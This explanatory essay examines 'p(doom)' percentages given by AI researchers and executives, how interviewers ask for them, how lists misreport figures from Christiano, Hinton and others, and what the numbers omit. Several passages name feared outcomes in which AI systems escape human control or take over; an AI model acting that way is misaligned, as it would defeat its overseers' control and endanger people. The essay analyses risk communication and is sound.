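# AI risk percentages in interviews and the news: why they are asked for, how researchers answer, and what the public hears

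## What an AI risk percentage states and what it leaves out

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Since 2023, journalists, podcast hosts and panel moderators have regularly asked AI researchers and company executives for their p(doom). Answers range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to more than 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

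The worry behind the question is that AI systems could come to outperform people at most intellectual work while pursuing goals that nobody intended. Researchers use "alignment" for the effort to prevent this, and "loss of control" or "AI takeover" for severe failures of that effort. For some, AI risk also includes disasters that people cause with AI's help, such as an engineered pandemic.

The programmer Tim Tyler is presumed to have first used the term p(doom) in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members took an early interest in AI risk. Some LessWrong readers later assumed that the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had coined it, though he dislikes it. For more than a decade it remained shorthand among forum members and AI researchers. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists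 in the field, began to warn the public about AI. That July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering p(doom) predictions for the past few months. By December, Fast Company had published *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), which showed readers how to work out their own score. In 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label after the term.

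### Credences and crash rates

A p(doom) figure is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls the practice of giving such figures pseudo-scientific, but correctly explains that someone with a p(doom) of 0.1 thinks the event is 10% likely.

A choice between two tickets gives the statement a more exact meaning. Both tickets carry the same prize. One pays out if the event happens. The other pays out if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red, produces a red ball. Someone who doesn't mind which ticket she gets has a credence of 10% in the event. (For human extinction the test has an obvious flaw, since nobody could collect.)

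Investigators calculate an airline crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. People who dispute the rate can recount, and one more safe landing barely changes it. Nobody can calculate a rate for AI catastrophe this way, because humanity has only one history and no such catastrophe has happened in it. The credence has to rest on arguments, analogies and judgement, so it can change a lot without any accident occurring. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. His remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

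The two sorts of number often appear side by side. PauseAI, a campaign group, publishes a ranked list that includes Bengio's and Elon Musk's personal figures alongside the risks of one trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack in a given year. The roulette risk is about 17% because one of the revolver's six chambers is loaded. People can count shark attacks, but Bengio's and Musk's figures are personal beliefs. Readers can compare the numbers but can't tell from the list how much evidence supports each one.

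Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison seems fair as a point about how much risk people accept, because someone who sincerely believes the risk is 10% has reason to act on it even if the figure isn't based on data. It is much weaker as a point about evidence. Boeing's engineer would base her figure on test flights and failed components, while a 10% from inside an AI lab, as Axios also notes, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

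Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration. When a good weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and p(doom) will have one outcome at most. But anyone can check today whether a person's credences are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. For example, a person can't consistently give extinction a higher probability than a class of disasters that includes it.

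### Four omissions

That check requires knowing what each figure refers to, and a bare percentage doesn't settle it.

An AI risk percentage alone doesn't specify the event it refers to. In the Spectator article, doom means that a superintelligence kills all humans. If Anyone Builds It also includes "similarly disastrous outcomes", and Axios uses the word for several paths to catastrophe, from bad actors with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of things going "really, really badly". If AI helped a dictator rule the whole world permanently but almost everyone lived, that would count as doom under only some of these definitions.

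A bare figure also has no time horizon. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said openly in 2024 that his 50% was for an undefined period. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, and she said about 20%, off the top of her head. Her own death is a different event again, since an AI disaster could kill her and spare most people. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic spoke in September 2026 of the next decade. The length of the period can matter more than any difference of opinion. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to just under 10% over ten years and to more than half by 2100, so two people who agree about the yearly risk could give answers that differ by a factor of five.

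A risk percentage may also be conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is the case. For p(doom), the two assumptions that matter most are that someone builds AI far more capable than people, and that society responds to the danger in some particular way or fails to respond. A person who doubts that such AI will arrive soon can have a low unconditional figure but a much higher conditional one.

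Finally, a risk percentage leaves out whose judgement it reflects. It may be the speaker's own estimate, reached by her own reasoning, or a combined estimate that also gives weight to what other people think, which is sensible when equally informed colleagues disagree. Hinton has put his own estimate at more than 50% and his combined estimate at 10–20%. Neither misstates his view, but a listener who hears only one figure can't tell which kind it is.

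### One researcher, four true answers

An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. A researcher holds these three beliefs:

- There is a 60% chance that someone builds superhuman AI by 2045.
- If someone builds it, there is a 25% chance that humans lose control of it.
- If humans lose control, there is a 40% chance that they go extinct.

To get the probability that all three things happen, she multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, and then by the probability of the third given both. Her 25% for loss of control is the average of 40% without new safeguards and 10% with them, because she considers the two situations equally likely.

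| What the interviewer might mean by "your p(doom)" | Her answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if someone builds superhuman AI | 25% | as stated |
| Someone builds it by 2045 and humans lose control | 15% | 0.60 × 0.25 |
| Someone builds it by 2045, humans lose control and go extinct | 6% | 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40 |
| Loss of control, if someone builds it without new safeguards | 40% | as stated |

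All four answers are truthful, and the largest is nearly seven times the smallest. If an interviewer asks only for her p(doom), she chooses which of them to give.

The table isn't exhaustive. The 15% covers only AI built by 2045, so her answer to the same question without a deadline would be higher unless she is sure nobody will build it later. The 6% covers only one route to extinction, and she may also think a war fought with AI weapons could kill everyone while humans are still nominally in charge. If her colleagues estimate 3% where she estimates 15%, and she gives their view the same weight as her own, her combined estimate is 9%.

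Matching figures can also mislead. Another researcher might put the chance of superhuman AI by 2045 at only 20%, but think that humans would lose control of it in three cases out of four. His figure is also 15%. The two researchers would disagree about most of what matters for policy, including how urgent the problem is and whether existing safety methods work well, but a list of p(doom) figures would show the same number for both.

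### Christiano, Amodei and Leike

Online lists of p(doom) figures, for example, commonly give a single figure of 50% for Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team until 2021.

Christiano's earlier figure was much lower. On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, he discussed a 10–20% "hit to human potential in expectation". This is an average loss, which is not quite the same as the probability of an event. A 15% average loss could mean a 15% chance of losing everything or a 30% chance of losing half. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether Christiano meant the loss if alignment definitely fails or the loss given that it may or may not fail, which few later interviewers would ask. Christiano said that his figure was unconditional, and that he would put the loss close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as it could.

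In March 2023, a list in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* put Christiano's estimate at 10–20%. A month later, the hosts of the podcast Bankless asked him: "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?" They didn't specify a time frame or any conditions, and they left listeners to decide what "doom" meant. Christiano supplied some of these details in his answer. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quotes him as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Bove's headline, on 3 May, used the lower figure, while a headline in The Independent on the same day used the 50%.

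By then Christiano had already tried to clear the matter up. On 27 April 2023 he published a breakdown of his views, largely, he explained, because some people had misread numbers that he had given on a podcast. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces the full set:

- **An AI takeover: 22%.** Of this, 15 points are for systems that humans build. The other 7 are for a takeover further down the line, by smarter systems that AI has built.
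- **Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI: 20%.** Powerful here means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- **Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years: 46%.** This consists of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

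The three events overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. The 50% in the lists is closest to the 46%, which is for the broadest of the three. Of those 46 points, 26 are for outcomes in which most people are still alive at the end of the ten years. Anyone who reads the listed 50% as Christiano's probability that AI kills everyone overstates it by a factor of more than two and a half, because even his 20% is for the death of "most humans", by which he meant more than half of them.

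He gave two figures in one interview, the 10–20% that appears in the March list and the 50% that appears in later ones. He may have grown somewhat more worried between 2021 and 2023, but a simpler explanation for the difference is that the people who compiled the lists chose his figures for different events.

Even the broadest category has an unclear boundary. A commenter on Young's post objected that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly bad, such as a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years with AI's help and then falls.

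Christiano's figures account for the efforts that people will realistically make to avoid disaster. In the discussion under his post, he estimated that if nobody made any, the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would rise from 15% to about 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, however far into the future, he thought it would be more like 80–90%. He added that it mattered a lot what "no effort" meant, and that he wasn't sure the idea was fully coherent. He told readers to treat all these numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that.

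A breakdown of this kind allows a consistency check that a single figure doesn't. By Christiano's numbers, if humanity ruins its future within the ten years, the chance that most people die in those years is 20 divided by 46, or about 43%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Dividing 9 by 12 gives 75%. So although Buterin's overall figure is roughly a quarter of Christiano's, he seems to think that doom, if it happens, is considerably more likely to kill most or all people soon. The overall figures alone don't show this difference, though the comparison is rough because the two men used different time horizons.

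In September 2026 Christiano made another statement, this time without a number. According to Axios, he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could die if that happens. Both claims are conditional, so turning them into a p(doom) would require his probability that humanity will build superintelligence without more robust alignment, which he didn't give.

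Amodei has explained his figures less fully. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, counting misuse by people and states as well as failures of the models themselves. He gave no timeframe. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The wording doesn't support reporting this as a rise to the top of his earlier range, because "really, really badly" may cover more or less than a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and he didn't state a condition or distinguish his own estimate from a combined one in either interview. At least one widely read list gives the older range with the newer interview's date, as though he had said 10–25% in 2025.

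Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before he moved to Anthropic, appears in lists of p(doom) estimates with 10–90%. In the 2023 exchange quoted in If Anyone Builds It, the interviewer suggests this range first, saying that he hasn't spent much time pinning down his own p(doom) but guesses it is more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replies, "That's probably the range I would give too." The range is not a statistical interval, and its midpoint of 50% is no one's estimate. The date usually given for it, 12 July 2023, also looks wrong. The source is the Fast Company article, which came out on 7 December, so somebody has probably swapped the day and the month.

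Other ranges have similar histories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is listed at 5–50% based on an answer from 2011. His interviewer had asked about human extinction from badly done AI, a better question than most that came later. Legg replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon. He was giving the range of estimates he considered reasonable in that scenario. Astral Codex Ten lists him at 50%, with a note that he was answering "a somewhat related question".

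### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he and Soares object to expressing the risk as a single probability. In a footnote to the page where they collect other people's figures, they argue in If Anyone Builds It that a high p(doom) lumps together two very different kinds of pessimist: those who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe and those who think it can but won't.

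Two people can give the same risk percentage but disagree about whether government action would help. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe is 80% likely whatever governments do. Another thinks it is 95% likely if governments do nothing and 5% likely if they act firmly, and that there is a one-in-six chance they will act firmly. The second person's overall estimate is also 80%, because five-sixths of 95% plus one-sixth of 5% is 80%. But only the second person has a strong reason to push for government action, since they think firm action would lower the risk by 90 percentage points.

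Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the confusion could itself do harm. If most people with high figures think disaster is preventable but expect it anyway, and everybody assumes they think it is unavoidable, people may give up, and a preventable disaster would happen because nobody tried to prevent it. They offer no data for this conjecture about psychology. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers like baseball cards, when in their view even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting the field down.

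Yudkowsky has proposed asking people for the minimum policy, both necessary and sufficient, that they think would prevent extinction, instead of asking for a percentage. Their answers would show how they think the danger works. Members of LessWrong soon objected that the question doesn't specify whether the policy is one government's or that of all the signatories to a treaty, or what counts as preventing extinction. A policy might reduce the risk to 10% or to 1%, and anyone who wants to say which is good enough has to state probabilities again.

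Other researchers see nothing wrong with asking for the probability of an AI takeover, provided that the interviewer names the event and the period and asks for two probabilities, one assuming that society makes a serious effort to prevent it and one assuming that it doesn't. The answers would distinguish the two pessimists, since one would say 80% in both cases and the other would say 5% with the effort and 95% without it. This reply seems to meet the objection as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, because they criticise giving a single probability and themselves contrast it with giving several that each assume a different response.

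 The reply therefore meets the objection in the form they give it.

It works only if people can picture the assumption, and Christiano's trouble with "no effort" shows how hard that is. A popular choice is to assume that someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. But developers will probably be using different techniques by the time anyone builds it, so the answer may overstate the actual danger.

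An interviewer can find out whether a figure is conditional by asking, as Filan did with Christiano in one sentence in 2021. It is harder to keep the condition attached afterwards. Christiano published a full breakdown within days of the Bankless interview, naming every event and marking every overlap, but lists of AI risk percentages still give his figure as 50%.

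## Why interviewers ask for a number

Christiano's breakdown tells a reader far more than any single percentage, but interviewers go on asking for the percentage. A common explanation is that the media have an incentive to ask. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

- A number draws more attention than a qualified answer.
- Outlets and hosts gain from attention.
- They therefore ask for numbers, and prefer guests who give them.

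The claim that outlets gain from attention is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Most people who read news online spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined, so editors compete for very little time. The rest of the argument is less certain, and most of the evidence for it comes from subjects other than AI.

### Headlines and clicks

Editors at Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. These tests ran from January 2013 to April 2015, according to PsyPost. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 of the tests and kept 12,448 after applying filters they had chosen in advance. Those tests covered 53,699 headlines, displayed about 205 million times. Visitors clicked on 1.39% of the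 displays on average.

The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated how the mix affected clicks on the same story. In a headline of average length (15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so a 2.3% rise takes the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 displays. Other differences in wording can matter much more. Four headlines for one story about cannabis had click rates ranging from 0.58% to 0.94%.

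A later preprint, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found a larger effect. Headlines that were negative and also drew attention to group identities had a 9.9% higher click rate.

Neither team tested numbers, so these results don't show whether the percentage in a p(doom) headline attracts readers. "Doom" is a negative word with or without one. The experiments also don't settle whether qualifications put readers off. Robertson and colleagues found that longer headlines got more clicks and more complex ones got fewer, and a qualification usually makes a headline both longer and more complex. The tests are also limited evidence about the effect of single words, because Upworthy randomised which visitors saw which headline but its editors chose the words. A headline containing "awful" may have differed from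 its rivals in other ways too.

### Scientists and pundits

Research on science news gives some support to the idea that experts and their employers adapt to what the media want. Petroc Sumner and colleagues, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the journal article did. When a release contained such exaggeration, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration was therefore present before a journalist wrote anything. But the researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which weakens the case that the media reward exaggeration.

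Journalists don't always seek out people with extreme things to say. In *Interactions with the Mass Media* (2008), Hans Peter Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,354 epidemiologists and stem cell researchers in five countries and found that those with the most media contacts tended to be productive researchers in leading positions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the political experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The correlation could arise because producers pick confident guests, because regular appearances make people confident, or both.

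Tetlock's finding supports only part of the argument about p(doom). He asked his experts for numerical probabilities himself. Television producers mostly didn't ask for them, and the prominent experts had become prominent by talking in words rather than numbers. If producers prefer anything here, it is confidence. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is confident, but so is a flat statement that AI will kill everyone, and Leike's 10–90% is a numerical answer that expresses hardly any confidence.

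### A question with its own jingle

The AI podcast Doom Debates is the closest match to the incentive argument. Its host, Liron Shapira, has a fixed segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?", written with a trademark sign. In Shapira's *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the segment starts two minutes in, and he introduces it as "the ultimate question that we ask here on the show". Helps, a science educator whose YouTube channel has about two million subscribers, said 70% by 2100 and about 5% by 2040. Shapira, whose own figure is 50%, told Helps he was "out-dooming" the host.

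Helps called these loose numbers that came from his gut. In the episode's written introduction, though, he "calculates" a p(doom) of 70%, followed by a screaming-face emoji. The teaser that opens the recording features a higher figure, 95%, which is his probability that AI will kill us if it becomes able to. A careful listener can work out from the clip that the figure is conditional, but it goes by in a few seconds.

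If the 95% applies at both dates, the three figures together imply that Helps sees only about a 5% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone by 2040 (5 divided by 95), but a 74% chance that it will be able to by 2100 (70 divided by 95). His disagreement with people who expect disaster soon is mostly about timing. Shapira brought this out by asking about 2040 as well, so the segment isn't only an attempt to get a striking number.

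Shapira asks the question even in episodes about something else. When the alignment researcher Alex Turner came on after resigning from Google DeepMind over a military contract, Shapira still spent three and a half minutes on it. He sometimes puts the answer in the title, as in "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)" for an episode with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, though the title of Helps's episode has no number.

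Shapira thinks the answer gives him about one bit of useful information, enough to tell whether the guest is between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. He cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, which he thinks became much clearer once Tegmark had answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. But he also says he made the question a recurring segment because the phrase spreads well. He asks viewers for donations, so a wider audience presumably helps to pay for the show, and it also serves his aim of getting more people to worry about AI. His is only one show, but he openly acknowledges that both explanations are true.

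### Fridman and Pichai

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his p(doom). Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows that Fridman first called p(doom) a "ridiculous concept" and gave his own figure of about 10%. Pichai didn't give a number. He said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but that if p(doom) is high, all of humanity will at some point want to lower it, so the danger partly corrects itself. Fridman praised the answer and didn't press him for a percentage.

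Google's chief executive gave no number, but his answer still went into the highlights in the first two minutes of the episode, and Windows Central based a headline on the words "pretty high". This suggests that an answer can be valuable without a number, although he will get attention for almost anything he says about extinction. The Windows Central article took a number from elsewhere, telling readers that "multiple reports" suggested a 99.999999% probability that AI could end humanity, which is the figure Yampolskiy posted as his own in March 2024.

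The episode also shows how an answer given in words can be transcribed wrongly. In the transcript of the highlights, Pichai says in the same sentence that his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", while in the transcript of the full conversation he says he does think the risk is pretty high. The podcast warns that its human transcribers may make mistakes, and one of these versions must be wrong. This kind of error would have been easier to spot if Pichai had said 10%.

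### The Schumer forum

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), people in the room said that he began by asking every participant for their p(doom). One of them called this "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed only that the topic had come up, and wouldn't give his own figure.

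The question doesn't appear in Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), which asks for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and begs the participants to find fresh metaphors. This is only weak evidence against the Axios report, since he could easily have added the question on the spot. The report seems credible, but its claim that he asked everybody rests on unnamed sources.

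If this is right, media incentives probably don't explain the whole demand, since a senator gets no clicks from asking in a closed meeting. Schumer did have a varied group to make sense of. His office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* names Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, but also Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Attendees told reporters of a clear divide over the size of the risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Senator Todd Young, who helped to run the forum, said there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. Asking everyone at the table for a percentage is a crude but quick way to get such a scale. Schumer said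 afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

### Who gets onto the lists

Other people compile the answers into lists and choose whom to include. Every researcher quoted on the page from *If Anyone Builds It* signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun, who thinks the risk is negligible, isn't on that page, but he is on PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. There, the campaigners warn that definitions differ and invite readers to join them, "however high your p(doom) is".

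Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* accompanies an academic book on extinction risk. It groups people by whether they think external controls on AI can work, and flags anyone who leads or co-founded a company that builds frontier systems. It warns against comparing the figures directly, although it plots them all on one scale from 0% to 100%.

People who compile risk estimates have trouble recording answers given in words. One widely read online table lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at ">0%". According to the table's notes, Altman considers the risk big enough to take seriously and Hassabis considers it worth researching really carefully. In a column that also contains 85% and 90%, ">0%" reads as "slightly more than nothing", which neither remark suggests. The table also lists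 Fridman at 10%, based on his interview with Pichai, but doesn't include Pichai.

In 2026 a developer announced a search tool for 392 episodes of AI safety podcasts and reported that p(doom) figures in them ran from 10% to 99%. The announcement put Pichai at about 10%, but that was Fridman's figure. Pichai hadn't specified one, as the Argentine newspaper El Cronista had reported. It also put Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, at around 20%. That looks like another mix-up, because in 2023 he wrote that doom was 70% likely and that anyone below about 20% was being very unreasonable.

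Readers on the forum where the post appeared raised the more basic objection that the range left out everyone who gives a figure below 10% or refuses to give one. They said this was because people who go on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, tend to be more worried than other people. The developer agreed. Sceptics such as LeCun rarely appear on these shows, and when they do they usually dispute the question.

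An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 2%, for an average of 11.6%. Podcast hosts invite half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others, or ten worried guests and eight unworried ones. If half of the unworried guests refuse to give a figure, listeners hear ten answers of 50% and four of 2%. Those answers average about 36%, roughly three times the average for all 100 researchers. This happens even though every guest answers sincerely, without the shading of answers that economists study in models of strategic forecasting.

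The effect will vary by show. Shapira invites people to argue with him, and by his count more than a third of his guests either give a figure he considers absurdly low, such as 0.1%, or get stuck on whether the question makes sense. A listener who hears a guest refuse at least learns that some people won't give a number, but a range compiled from the episodes leaves those refusals out.

### What listeners get from a number

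Some people who work on AI risk defend the question because it brings out views their colleagues otherwise leave unstated. They say that colleagues can seem cheerful and never mention that they expect a catastrophe. When asked how high the risk is, these colleagues say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. When asked for a percentage, they often reveal that they think disaster is more likely than not, sometimes after complaining about the question.

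This account of what the number adds seems right to me, and it is the best reason to doubt that interviewers ask for it only because of incentives.

A percentage gives others a specific claim to question. If a researcher says 25%, they can ask why she still works at an AI company or why she said 10% last year. If she says only "serious risk", it is hard to show later that she misled anyone, because the phrase could mean 1% or 60%. Tetlock defends precise forecasts on similar grounds. Percentages also reach non-specialists, and in September 2026 Axios observed that people outside the labs increasingly hear them as a safety alarm.

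The other supposed advantages are less certain. Listeners can compare two percentages more easily than two adjectives, but the comparison misleads them if the speakers mean different events, as Christiano's figures showed. A percentage may also be easier to remember than a paragraph of conditions, but people could well remember the number and forget what it was about.

### How to tell the explanations apart

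Both explanations predict that interviewers will ask for numbers, so counting how often they ask can't show which explanation is right. A useful study would have to look at cases where their predictions differ.

The simplest starting point is an experiment like Upworthy's. An outlet would write four headlines for one interview and show them to readers at random:

| | Without conditions | With conditions |
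|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Researcher sees 10% risk of AI takeover | Researcher sees 10% risk of AI takeover by 2100 if safety work stalls |
| **Words** | Researcher sees serious risk of AI takeover | Researcher sees serious risk of AI takeover by 2100 if safety work stalls |

All four are about equally gloomy, so any difference in clicks between the rows would be due to the number. A week later, the outlet could ask readers what the researcher had claimed, to test whether numbers help people remember and compare claims. If a number affects clicks only as much as one negative word did at Upworthy, each side of the comparison would need roughly two million displays for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

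Measuring clicks and memory still wouldn't show what interviewers want. To study that, researchers could give editors the same transcript and pay some of them by clicks and others by how well readers understand the guest's view. If the editors paid by clicks chose the bare percentage far more often, that would be good evidence for the incentive argument. Transcripts of real interviews would help too. A host who wants information has more reason than one who wants attention to ask which event the number refers to, by when and on what assumptions, and to be as interested in 0.1% as in 90%.

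The hardest part to test is whether hosts prefer guests who give numbers. Researchers would need to know whom each show invited, who declined, whom it invited back, how famous each person was, and what estimate each had given privately beforehand. Without the private estimates, they couldn't tell whether a host favours people with high figures or people willing to state any figure.

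## How researchers adjust the number they give in public

A host picks the guests and the question, but the guest picks the answer. A researcher who hears the p(doom) question can respond in several ways:

- She can refuse to give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did so in September 2026, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were on "literal extinction", but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.
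- She can give a range, such as Leike's 10–90%, or only a lower limit, such as the "more than 10%" that Hubinger gave in the same week as Wolfe's post.
- She can give a combined estimate instead of her own, as Hinton often does.
- She can soften her answer by choosing a lower figure or milder words than she believes, because of how people would react.
- She can sharpen it by choosing a higher figure or stronger words, again because of how people would react.
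- She can publish a standing statement of her views and refer people to it, as Christiano did with his breakdown in 2023.

A researcher might adjust her estimate to reflect her colleagues' opinions, or soften it because of how the audience might react. Both can produce the same number, so listeners can't tell from the figure alone which she has done. Of the two reasons, only her colleagues' opinions are evidence about the risk.

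### Hinton's answers since 2023

Hinton has answered the question many times, and on one occasion he explained why his public figure was lower than his own estimate.

In March 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton still worked at Google, Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked him about the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. Silva-Braga told Hinton he could laugh the question off, and Hinton did laugh, saying the chance was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He then called it "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say." News articles repeated "not inconceivable", often without the rest of the exchange.

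He may not have had a number to give in the CBS interview, because his views were changing quickly. Earlier in the interview he had said that until recently he expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. His job may also have kept him from giving a number. He resigned from Google later that year so that he could speak more freely about existential risks, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

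At a 2024 question session held by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures for the risk from AI. He said he actually thought it was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

His other answers from 2024 and 2025 refer to several different events. BNN Bloomberg, Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI*, TechSpot and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reported four of them:

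| Date | Interview | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | BNN Bloomberg | 50–50 | AI outsmarts humanity |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Catastrophe for humanity within 30 years |
| Spring 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI eventually takes control away from humans |
| July 2025 | On stage with the journalist Nicholas Thompson | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" within 20 years |

The 50–50 in the first row and the "more than 50%" from METR are estimates of different things, because a machine can outsmart people without killing them. Hinton gave 10–20% both for a catastrophe within 30 years and for a loss of control with no deadline. Loss of control would normally be more likely, but the range is wide enough to cover both. Protothema reported the December answer as a warning that the danger had increased, although Hinton had given the same range at METR that year.

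He also gave some of his reasoning in the Radio 4 interview. According to ZME Science, he said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but nobody could calculate 10% or 20% from it.

The figure in the last row came from the interviewer. Thompson said that Hinton, going by his public comments, had put the risk of something catastrophic at about 20% in the next 20 years, and asked if this was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, adding that these numbers were all just gut feelings and that there was no really good way to estimate any of them. Thompson had taken the top of the range Hinton gave on Radio 4 and shortened the period by ten years. Digital Watch nevertheless credits Hinton with "estimating" the 20% in its summary of the conversation. Thompson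 and Hinton also agreed on stage that the figure meant a 20% chance that AI devours everybody, not a certainty that it devours 20% of people.

On 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's claim of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* has the fullest account. Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. He said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. When Derbyshire repeated the 10% without that qualification, he said yes. "Wow... oh my God," she replied. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) shows that *Newsnight* opened its X post about the interview with her restatement.

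Hinton gave his own figure at METR, but on *Newsnight* he was assessing someone else's. A person can call 10% "not unreasonable" while believing 5%, 17% or 55%, because the phrase means only that a sensible person could hold that view. His answer therefore doesn't show that his estimate had fallen since 2024.

Hinton then had to defend his 10–20% against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said on a New York Times podcast in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the number was "not grounded on science". One of those predictions, made in 2016, was that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton told Thompson in 2025 that he had been wrong by about a factor of three.

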